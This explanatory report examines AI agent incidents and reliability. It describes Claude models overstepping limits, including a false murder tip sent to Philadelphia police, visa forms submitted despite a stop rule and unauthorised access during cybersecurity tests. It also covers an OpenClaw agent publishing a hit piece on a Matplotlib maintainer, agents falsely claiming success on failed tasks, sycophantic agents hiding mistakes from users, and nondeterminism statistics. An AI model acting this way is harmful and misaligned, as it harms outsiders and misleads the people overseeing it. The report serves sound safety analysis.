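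Whether an action does harm also depends on the page, since the same words typed into a practice form for web designers would hurt nobody. Anthropic presumably meant the ban on "anything destructive" to cover harmful consequences in general, but such a rule works only if the model correctly judges what a submission will do. In this case the model either misjudged the consequences or ignored them.

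A harness can instead permit a few kinds of action and refuse everything else. Browsers mostly use GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to send information, such as a completed form. A harness that allowed only GET requests would probably have stopped the tip, even if nobody had thought about murder cases. It would also block some harmless searches, and on badly built websites even a GET request can change something. Anthropic could also have run the test on saved copies of web pages, where a submitted form wouldn't reach anyone, although copies don't respond as live sites do.

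The list was only part of the cause. A temporary worker given the same instructions would be unlikely to pose as a murder witness, because people follow many unwritten rules. Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip even though it could almost certainly have explained, if asked, why false tips are harmful.

In another case, Claude apparently did have a written limit. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Claude submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". This appears to be the case Stan describes, citing the New York Times, in which Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, none of which the department processed. If Claude's instructions told it to stop before submitting, adding a rule about forms to Haiku's list might not have prevented the false tip either.

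In the other cases in Anthropic's report, Claude gets around technical limits or charges to complete a task. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip doesn't fit that description well, because the model faced no obstacle. Training a model to give up sooner at obstacles would do little to prevent cases like this.

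### Eighty-one days

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Detection took 72 of those days. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases came from a review of old transcripts that began in July. Anthropic started with its cybersecurity tests, where it had more serious events to investigate. Models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. The review reached milder cases such as the tip only later. Starting with the serious cases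 makes sense when there is a backlog, but this one existed because nobody had checked the submissions as the model made them.

The other nine days are harder to defend. Anthropic may have needed time to confirm what had happened and find similar cases, but it could have sent the police a short warning before finishing a full report. If detectives had been working on the tip, they would have spent those days looking for a witness Anthropic already knew was invented.

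The police had no good way to find this out themselves, because many real tips are probably also anonymous and vague. After Anthropic's call, officers found the message in the website's records, marked as spam for reasons they didn't explain, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to investigators. The department said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, adds that police officials met with representatives of Anthropic.

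Anthropic also notified the other agencies involved and briefed the White House. According to Stan, officials then said that AI companies must fix security incidents involving their models and tell the affected parties. A duty to notify would help with delays like the nine-day one, but not with incidents the company hasn't noticed.

Anthropic has changed its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Cutting the connection is an enforced limit, unlike the list. Rijo reports that the new monitoring tools blocked every case in the report, but this is a weak test because Anthropic already knew about those cases, and the next harmful submission may look different.

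Anthropic had allowed internet access in some evaluations so that it could grade Claude on real tasks. While the suspension keeps those tests offline, customers' agents still use live websites, so new problems of this sort are more likely to appear first in someone's ordinary work. Anthropic is still reviewing a much larger set of transcripts, including some from its own everyday use of Claude, and plans to report what it finds.

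### A refused contribution and an angry post

Anthropic could identify the model, the instructions and the submission, but Scott Shambaugh had much less information when an agent attacked him in February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. A GitHub account named crabby-rathbun had sent the project a pull request that would make a small part of it faster. Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and concluded that the account was running on OpenClaw.

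Shambaugh closed the request. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. In the title, it called the affair "gatekeeping". PC Gamer quotes Shambaugh's complaint that the post described the refusal in the language of oppression.

Shambaugh explains the more ordinary reasons for the refusal in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions because reviewing them takes up volunteers' time. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners so that a newcomer could learn how the project works, and an agent gains nothing from that. He had found the possible improvement himself, and had spent longer measuring it and writing it up than he would have spent making the change.

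In later discussion, the maintainers decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anybody. Shambaugh couldn't have avoided the quarrel by refusing the code on those grounds, as one reader suggested, because the maintainers hadn't yet reached that conclusion. Volunteers are also entitled to decide whose work they spend their time reviewing.

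Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. This is one person's impression of scattered comments, but the pattern is plausible because people who followed those links had seen only the agent's version. Checking that version meant reading a technical discussion on GitHub, which takes far longer than reading a blog post.

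The technology news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. It took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh suspects that a chatbot made up plausible quotations because it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI programs. The agent didn't cause this mistake, and the journalists should have caught it. But Shambaugh was in the news only because of the agent's false account of him, and now he had a second one to correct.

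Matt writes in *Misaligned PRs* that the agent later apologised. An apology on a blog may not reach the people who read the accusation, and the agent remained active on GitHub.

### What the operator had told the agent

MJ Rathbun's operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to test whether an AI could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator said the agent's job was to find bugs in such projects, fix them and submit the changes. The operator denied ordering the attack and said they had not reviewed the post before it went up.

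An OpenClaw agent also works from a file called SOUL.md, which describes its personality. Shambaugh quotes the default version, which includes "have opinions", "be resourceful before asking" and an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is. The operator shared a more combative version, with instructions not to stand down when right and to push back if anyone tried to intimidate the agent. A section presented as the only real rule banned being an "asshole" and leaking private information, and described everything else as "fair game".

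This list of prohibitions was shorter than Haiku's, for a task nearly as open-ended. One of the two rules arguably covered the attack, but it was too vague to be of much use alongside several lines that encouraged the agent to be combative. The operator wasn't certain where some of the lines came from, so the agent may have added part of that combative tone itself.

Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh had set out two possible explanations. A person might have told the agent to write the post or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it, or the attack might have resulted from the personality file without such an order. He considered the difference unimportant because either way, one person with a hundred agents could now harass thousands of people. He also pointed out that the agent had gone ahead with the attack, whereas ChatGPT or Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites.

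A commenter called "ag" thought a human was very likely behind the attack. The commenter objected that it matters a great deal whether a human or the agent was responsible, because people who can blame an agent can present their own bad behaviour as a technical error. The commenter also doubted that ordinary chatbots' refusals to write a hit piece prove much, since a person could ask for an emotional argument against discrimination instead.

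Whether the operator ordered the attack matters, at least for prevention. If the operator did, it was deliberate harassment, and a better personality file would not have stopped it. If the operator's denial is true, changing a few lines in that file might have been enough. The operator is anonymous and has an obvious reason to deny giving the order, so the denial can't settle the question. But the file makes it easier to believe, because it suggests how an agent could arrive at a personal attack without being asked for one. A named person had turned the agent down, and the agent had a blog and instructions not to back down.

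Even if the operator's account is true, calling the attack an accident is generous. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the post appeared and didn't explain why, which comes close to accepting what the agent had done.

### Safeguards that protect only the owner

As a precaution, the operator ran the agent on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the operator's real one, and gave it its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. A similar setup would probably have saved the family photographs of the developer whose home folder Claude Code wiped in December 2025.

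None of this helped Shambaugh. An agent needs only an account and a place to publish to attack somebody, and the operator had supplied both. Most of the safeguards in the earlier cases also protect only the owner. A backup restores the owner's files, and a read-only token protects the owner's database, but neither can take back a message that a stranger has received. To protect outsiders, the harness has to restrict what the agent sends. For example, the operator could have let the agent submit code freely but required approval for every blog post. A post about a named person takes a few minutes to read and, unlike a deletion command, is something anyone can understand.

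The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. That may be good for the operator's privacy, but it makes it harder for any of the companies to notice that an agent has begun a campaign against someone.

### Who could notice, and who could put it right

Shambaugh learned of the attack immediately, because the agent posted the link in reply to him, but he couldn't find a person to complain to. The Philadelphia police could have complained to the large company responsible for the tip, which had detailed records, but they didn't know there was anything to complain about.

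Once Anthropic had told the police that the tip was false, they could disregard it. The attack on Shambaugh was harder to undo. The operator could have shut down the agent and removed the post, but nobody could find everyone who had read it. Shambaugh, a volunteer, could only publish his own account and answer reporters' questions, which took him several days.

The two cases also differ in the source of the harm. In the police case, the model was acting out a visit to a website, and the harm came from the website being real. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that the company or the model set out to mislead detectives. The post about Shambaugh targeted him by name, and it could have damaged his reputation even if he had never seen it. The agent's model wrote the accusations, and its operator, knowingly or not, ran it with a personality that favoured confrontation. A better list of forbidden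 actions might have prevented the tip, but the attack called for reconsidering what the agent was supposed to be like.

### Were the harms small?

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases in its report as minimal. As far as anyone knows, that is accurate for the tip. No detective read it, and it contained no name, no description and nothing to follow up. Shambaugh kept his position in the project, and most of the comments he saw didn't side with the agent. Neither case looks like a disaster compared with the PocketOS deletion, which left car rental companies unable to identify their customers.

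The harm stayed small for reasons that had little to do with the agents. The police website marked the tip as spam, but nobody has explained why, so it is unclear whether it would catch another. A slightly more convincing tip, with a car colour and a first name, might have got through and taken up a day of an investigator's time, or pointed to a real person who lived on that street. Haiku's instructions did not rule out any of this. A more capable model could write a more convincing false tip, though it may also be less likely to send one.

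Shambaugh was better placed than most people to defend himself. He understood what an OpenClaw agent was, he had a blog, and the story was strange enough to interest reporters. A dental assistant with an ordinary employer and no website would have had a harder time if a similar post came up whenever somebody searched for their name. Later victims will also get less help from the press, because such attacks will no longer be news. An agent can write a plausible accusation in minutes, and Shambaugh's main concern was that employers, journalists and courts all assume a bad reputation takes some effort to create.

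Rijo notes that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had reviewed, so the tip could be one failure in a hundred runs or in a million. Without that rate, it is unclear whether harms of this size are significant in total.

The person running the agent also has less reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Crane lost a weekend to the PocketOS deletion and had a strong incentive to secure his tokens afterwards. The operator of MJ Rathbun lost nothing when the agent attacked Shambaugh, and could remain anonymous.

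## Why the same agent can behave well one day and badly the next

Because sampling is partly random, an agent can do a job well on Monday and badly on Tuesday with the same model, instructions and files. If Anthropic had run its web test a second time, Claude Haiku 4.5 might have left the police form alone. Researchers measure this variation by giving an agent the same task several times, but they mostly count successes and failures and rarely count accidents. Estimates of how randomness affects harm are therefore still mostly calculated rather than measured.

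### From scores to words

A model computes a score for every possible next piece of text. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T)]

Here zᵢ is the score of option i, pᵢ is its probability, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high scores.

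Suppose the agent on the nearly full laptop has written "The folder thesis-old looks outdated, so I will", and that only three words can come next. "Ask" has a score of 2, "archive" has 1 and "delete" has 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so "delete" has a probability of 1/11.11, or 9%.

| Temperature | "ask" | "archive" | "delete" |
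|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56.3% | 28.9% | 14.8% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes unlikely words rarer, but at 0.5 the agent would still write "delete" about once in 63 tries. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the word with the highest score instead.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

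A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the answer should always be the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which an open Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 pieces of text. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight as "New York City".

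The differences come from rounding, combined with the way servers handle many users at once:

1. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding has removed the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1.
2. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the chips divide up the additions, and so their order.
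3. The scores therefore change very slightly with the number of other people using the server. If two words have almost the same score, this can change which one comes out on top.
4. The chosen word becomes part of the text the model reads next, so all the later scores change too.

How busy the server is can affect the answer, although other users' text doesn't leak into it. When the researchers forced the additions into the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. With this fix, generating a set of answers in a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, a program for running language models. In 50 trials of the same prompt, SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs in its normal mode and always just one in its deterministic mode.

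People who use agents usually can't choose such a mode. Many can't choose the temperature either, because reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, don't offer the setting (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). An agent's surroundings also change between runs. A website may load too slowly, or a search may return a different page.

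### How one phrase can change a whole task

It makes little difference whether a chatbot writes "Queens" or "New York City". But when an agent writes a different word, it can lead to a different tool call, and the result of that call affects every later step.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real bug reports and feature requests, and checked each result with automated tests. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on every task. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For one model, the median split came at the fifth piece of text. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the split to the 56th piece but did not prevent it.

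One task was to change the part of Django, a toolkit for building websites, that splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 pieces of text. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first phrase led the agent to search a single file, and the agent later inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. After the second phrase, the agent searched the whole folder, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

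A single pair of runs can't prove that the phrase decided the outcome, since the agents could also have gone wrong later. To check, researchers would have to restart many runs from each phrase and compare the results. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), in which four models each attempted 100 tasks ten times, gives a reason for caution. Agreement between a model's runs on their second action was little or no better than chance at predicting whether its most common answer was right. Many different sequences of actions lead to the same result. But tasks with more steps did produce more distinct sequences, so an agent has more chances to do something unusual on a long job.

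On the laptop, one run might begin with "First I'll list the largest folders" and find "thesis-old" near the top. Another might begin with "First I'll look for temporary files" and free 60 gigabytes without reaching that folder. Both are sensible ways to start.

Commercial agents may vary more than the ones in the 60,000 runs, which always kept their full history. When Codex or OpenClaw condenses a long history, one run's summary may include an instruction that another's leaves out.

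### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. It measures whether an agent can repeat a success, which an average success rate doesn't show. Programmers often use a less strict measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense for code, because automated tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but an agent handling a customer's refund request usually gets only one attempt.

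To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. Then they calculate:

pass^k = the average, over all tasks, of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a set of a. The fraction is the chance that k trials picked at random from the n recorded ones are all successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, and k is 4. There are C(10, 4) = 210 ways to choose four trials, and C(8, 4) = 70 of them contain only successes. The estimated chance that the agent succeeds four times in a row is therefore 70/210, or 1/3, even though it succeeded in 80% of its trials. If the agent succeeds at a second task in all 10 trials, that task scores 1, and the average over both tasks is 2/3.

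Raising 0.8 to the fourth power would give 41% for the first task. That method tends to give too high a figure, because 8 out of 10 is only an estimate of the true success rate.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ widely in pass^4, the chance of succeeding at a task four times out of four, averaged over all tasks. Suppose both succeed in half of all attempts. If one always succeeds at the same half of the tasks, its pass^4 is 50%, and its owner can learn which tasks to give it. The other might have an even chance at every task, in which case its pass^4 is about 6% and its owner can't rely on it for any of them.

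Real agents are dependable on some tasks and inconsistent on others. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% in all five attempts. If it had had the same 34.4% chance at every task, it would have solved only about 0.5% of them all five times, so it was dependable on some of them. A stronger agent solved 63.5% on an average attempt and 49.1% in all five.

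### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, by running each one five times on every task. There were 165 general tasks that involve searching the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They scored a model's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36.

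Consistency was low for every model. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, which includes consistency as well as how well agents cope with reworded instructions and judge their own chances of success, improved only a little. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents also tended to take similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order. The order can matter a great deal, since an agent that deletes a folder before backing it up loses the contents.

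The same study also found that the newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often than older ones, and that serious violations were rare. So an agent that succeeds inconsistently doesn't necessarily cause frequent harm, but its behaviour is harder to predict from a few examples.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) analysed newer models in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. Part of their study used public results from Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 command-line tasks, with five runs per task.

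| Model | Tasks passed in the first run | Of these, tasks failed in a later run | Share of all tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 13 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 12 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 11 | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 11 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 21 | 42% |

Nearly half of Fable 5.1's passes were unreliable, and someone who tried the model only once on each task could not have told them from the reliable ones.

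Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had fewer mixed results than the models they replaced, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. On another set of tasks, which imitates professional work, Opus 5.5 was less consistent than Opus 5. Measured consistency can also change from one round of testing to another. When Sediqin and colleagues ran an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 87 of these professional tasks, it had mixed results on 25% of them. In a separate round with 50 of the same tasks, it had mixed results on 46%. Five runs per task therefore give only a rough idea of how consistent an agent is.

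Overall scores can look much steadier than results on individual tasks. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated a full set of tests three times with two models, and their success rates typically varied by only about one percentage point. That is good enough for ranking models. But *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two runs with almost the same total can have different results on many tasks.

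*AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeats of the same 32 test cases with a mid-range model, GLM-5.1. The model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 only some of the time. The overall quality score still had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, because the ups and downs mostly cancelled out in the total. But someone who asks an agent to sort their inbox gets the result of a single run, which may be good or bad.

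### The arithmetic of rare harm

Small risks add up over a long task. If each risky step has a probability p of causing harm, and the steps are independent of each other, the chance of at least one harmful step in n is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing harm at each of 200 risky steps, the chance that it causes harm at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The same formula works for whole tasks. If each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a company that runs 10,000 of them has about a 63% chance of at least one accident.

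These rates are only illustrations, because nobody has published a reliable figure for how often agents do serious damage. But they show how the PocketOS deletion could have been a rare event among many ordinary runs. If 20 million people each gave an agent one task a week, and one task in ten million ended in disaster, there would be two disasters a week on average. So accidents can make the news even if an agent almost never harms any particular user.

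The formula assumes independence, meaning that harm in one step or task doesn't change the chance of harm in another. This is often wrong within a single run. An agent that has mistaken the production system for a test copy will probably make several bad decisions. Suppose harmful steps always come in groups of four, but the average rate is still 0.1% per step. A run of 200 steps then has only about a 5% chance of containing any harmful steps, but a run that goes wrong contains four.

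Tasks can also fail together, because they share a model and a harness. As an extreme case, imagine a 1 in 10,000 chance that an update has a fault that makes every task harmful. Across 10,000 tasks, the chance of any harm is 0.01%, compared with 63% if each task independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. The average number of harmful tasks is one in both cases, but the shared fault would make all 10,000 harmful at once. A company that could repair one deleted database might not survive losing all its customers' databases at the same time.

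If the steps affect each other, the chance of at least one harmful step could be far below 18%, but it can't exceed 200 times 0.1%, or 20%. The bigger uncertainty is whether 0.1% is the right rate, and whether it stays the same as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found in 23,392 attempts that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became longer and more complex. With a fixed risk per step, it would fall slightly less than proportionally, which is why the estimate is 18% rather than 20%. Steps in long, complicated tasks are therefore probably riskier than steps in short ones, although the study measured failure rather than harm.

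### Would a perfectly consistent agent be safer?

A deterministic agent, one that always does the same thing with the same input, can be wrong every time. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that consistency is independent of correctness. On one expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while Doubao was more consistent but scored only 0.10 in all three. The script that deleted Craig's project would also have followed the same junctions and deleted the same live files on every run.

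Turning the temperature down can even make an agent worse. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model solved 31.4% of tasks with one harness at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. For another model, the setting made no clear difference.

Consistent failures have the advantage that a single test reveals them, so the developer can fix the fault or keep the agent away from that task. A deterministic system would also let investigators replay an accident exactly, but it behaves the same way only if the input is the same. A customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and Rabanser and colleagues found that many models are sensitive to such rewording. Real tasks also come with different files and histories, so a deterministic agent could still surprise its owner.

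Another objection is that agents catch many of their own mistakes. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to find the causes of agents' failures, notes that capable agents may repair an early error before it affects the result, while other errors lead to more errors until the task fails. A coding agent that mistypes a command usually gets an error message and tries again. Counting every mistake as final would therefore make agents look much less reliable than they are.

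Self-correction helps less with the accidents that matter most. Craig's agent told him about its mistake right after the deletion, but by then the files were gone. Agents also don't notice, or at least don't report, many of their failures. On Terminal-Bench, Sediqin and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 claimed success in 25% of the runs it had failed, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 31%. Those rates are down from 47% and 63% for the models they replaced, although the figures come from small numbers of failed runs.

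People are inconsistent too. A careful accountant can enter a wrong figure at the end of a long day, and the testers who approved dangerous commands got worse as the session went on. Companies accept this, so inconsistency alone is no reason to reject agents. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite their inconsistency because a programmer reviewed their work. They think an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if nobody checks its work.

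A person's mistakes are also easier to anticipate than an agent's. A manager may know that an employee is new or hasn't slept, both of which make mistakes more likely, but can't see a server's load or the result of a random draw. Asking the agent how confident it is doesn't solve this. On the general tasks, newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not noticeably better at telling which tasks they got wrong.

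### What a clean test leaves open

An agent that does no harm in one run of a test may do harm in another. When Anthropic reran one test scenario in September 2026, its models took harmful actions in some runs and not in others, at rates that differed by model. A tester who ran the scenario only once could easily have concluded that a model was safe.

A statistical rule of thumb is that if nothing goes wrong in n independent runs, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, the upper limit at 95% confidence. After 100 clean runs, the agent might still cause harm in 3% of tasks. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. An agent with that rate would pass a test of 100 runs 99% of the time, and a company that then gave it 10,000 tasks would have a 63% chance of at least one accident.

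Repeating the same tasks more often solves only part of the problem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the randomness between runs from the differences between tasks. For a test with M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is:

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M

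A test might have 50 tasks, with a variance of 0.09 between tasks and an average variance of 0.12 between runs of the same task. With one run per task, the standard error (the typical error in the estimated success rate) is about 6.5 percentage points. Ten runs per task reduce it to 4.5. Even infinitely many runs would leave an error of 4.2, which only adding tasks can reduce, because the other tasks the agent may face could be easier or harder than these 50.

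The formula also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the real ones. Milletarì and Kundu point out that if they aren't, more attempts can't correct the error. If Summer Yue was right to blame compaction, she could have repeated her test on the small inbox a thousand times without seeing the failure.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend changing the wording of instructions and the format of data between test runs, and deliberately making some tools fail. They suggest that rewording would have shown whether an agent reliably followed an instruction not to delete the database, like the one Replit's agent broke. It might have, but only if Replit had thought to test how the agent behaved during a code freeze.

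Limits enforced outside the model are much easier to test. An engineer can check a read-only token by sending one deletion request to a test copy with the same permissions, and the result doesn't depend on the model's output.

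## Agents that try to please: a shop run by Claude and a test with live assistants

Randomness makes an agent's mistakes vary from one run to the next, but sycophancy biases them towards whatever the person talking to the agent seems to want. A sycophantic agent might call a bad business plan excellent, as a chatbot might, and also order the stock for it.

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop, which lost money partly because Claude kept giving customers discounts and free goods. In February 2026 an assistant in a research project disabled its own email program when someone other than its owner asked it to. Testers provoked much of this behaviour on purpose, so neither experiment can show how often agents give in to people in ordinary use.

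### How human approval rewards agreement

Companies train chat models partly on people's opinions of their answers. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like. It gives each answer a score.
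3. The developer adjusts the first model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

This rewards the answers people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human choices that Anthropic had collected. For each pair, a language model recorded which answer had more of 23 features, such as truthfulness or agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted this formula to the choices:

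P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))]

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight αᵢ measures how strongly the feature influences people's choices. If A has more of a feature with weight 0.24 and the answers are otherwise equal, A's chance of winning is 56% instead of 50%. That is about the largest effect any single feature had. Agreement with the user's views consistently had one of the strongest effects. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so the two features can favor different answers when the user is wrong.

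The same study tested five assistants of the time. When a user answered a correct statement with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, a model's accuracy could fall by up to 27%.

Preference training doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. While Anthropic was training Claude 2 this way, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others did not, and the model was already sycophantic before this stage began. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that sycophancy grows if agreeing answers are overrepresented among those that score highest. For example, if a model agrees with a user's false claim in 30 of 100 answers, training towards high scores raises that rate when 5 of the 10 top-scoring answers agree and lowers it when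 only 2 do.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers and found a weaker preference for flattery than earlier research had. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the biggest differences often came where the user was right and deserved agreement. So the problem can't be blamed only on people rewarding flattery.

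Removing flattering examples from the training data may not prevent sycophancy either. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model became sycophantic after training on pairs of answers that contained almost no flattery. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time, so these pairs mostly rewarded correcting the user. The tendency depended on which models had written the answers, and it may have come from faint patterns spread across many answers.

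### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

User approval misled OpenAI both in training an update to its GPT-4o model and in deciding to release it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out the update in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

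According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. But none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a roughly 24-hour rollback to the previous version on Monday.

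OpenAI called this an early assessment, and nobody outside the company can check how much each change contributed. Still, the account is believable because it embarrasses the company, and it fits what Sharma and colleagues had found two years earlier. Trials that ask people whether they like a model are a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people like it. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when such trials look good.

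### Bad advice from a well-meaning user

According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a sycophantic agent might build a user's faulty reasoning into its plan, choose actions that fit the user's wrong assumptions, or pass on only the tool results that support those assumptions.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured how much this hurts agents' performance in *XYEval*. The name comes from the "XY problem", in which somebody asks for help with their attempted solution instead of the real difficulty. For example, a driver with a rattling engine might ask how to install a louder stereo. The researchers took tasks from six existing tests and added a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as that the fault lay in a particular file. The agent was free to ignore the suggestion, and the original solution still counted as correct.

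The table gives scores on Terminal-Bench, the command-line tasks, and on τ²-bench, a newer version of the simulated customer-service tasks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | With bad advice | τ²-bench | With bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4% | 36.0% | 88.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5% | 44.9% | 85.6% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4% | 53.9% | 91.4% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9% | 61.7% | 89.2% | 79.2% |
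| GPT 5.5 | 76.5% | 58.0% | 89.1% | 68.8% |

On Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model received bad advice it had written itself, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the advice for Claude and GPT. Claude may have resisted better partly because the advice it received was less persuasive. On τ²-bench, every model faced suggestions based on the same rules written by human experts, and Claude's performance still dropped the least.

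The simulated customers in τ²-bench would drop their bad idea as soon as the agent objected. The agent identified the problem in its private reasoning in an average of 92% of these conversations, but in 23% to 34% of those cases, depending on the Gemini model, it never told the customer. An agent can therefore carry out a request it has just identified as a mistake in its reasoning, and the user sees no sign of a problem.

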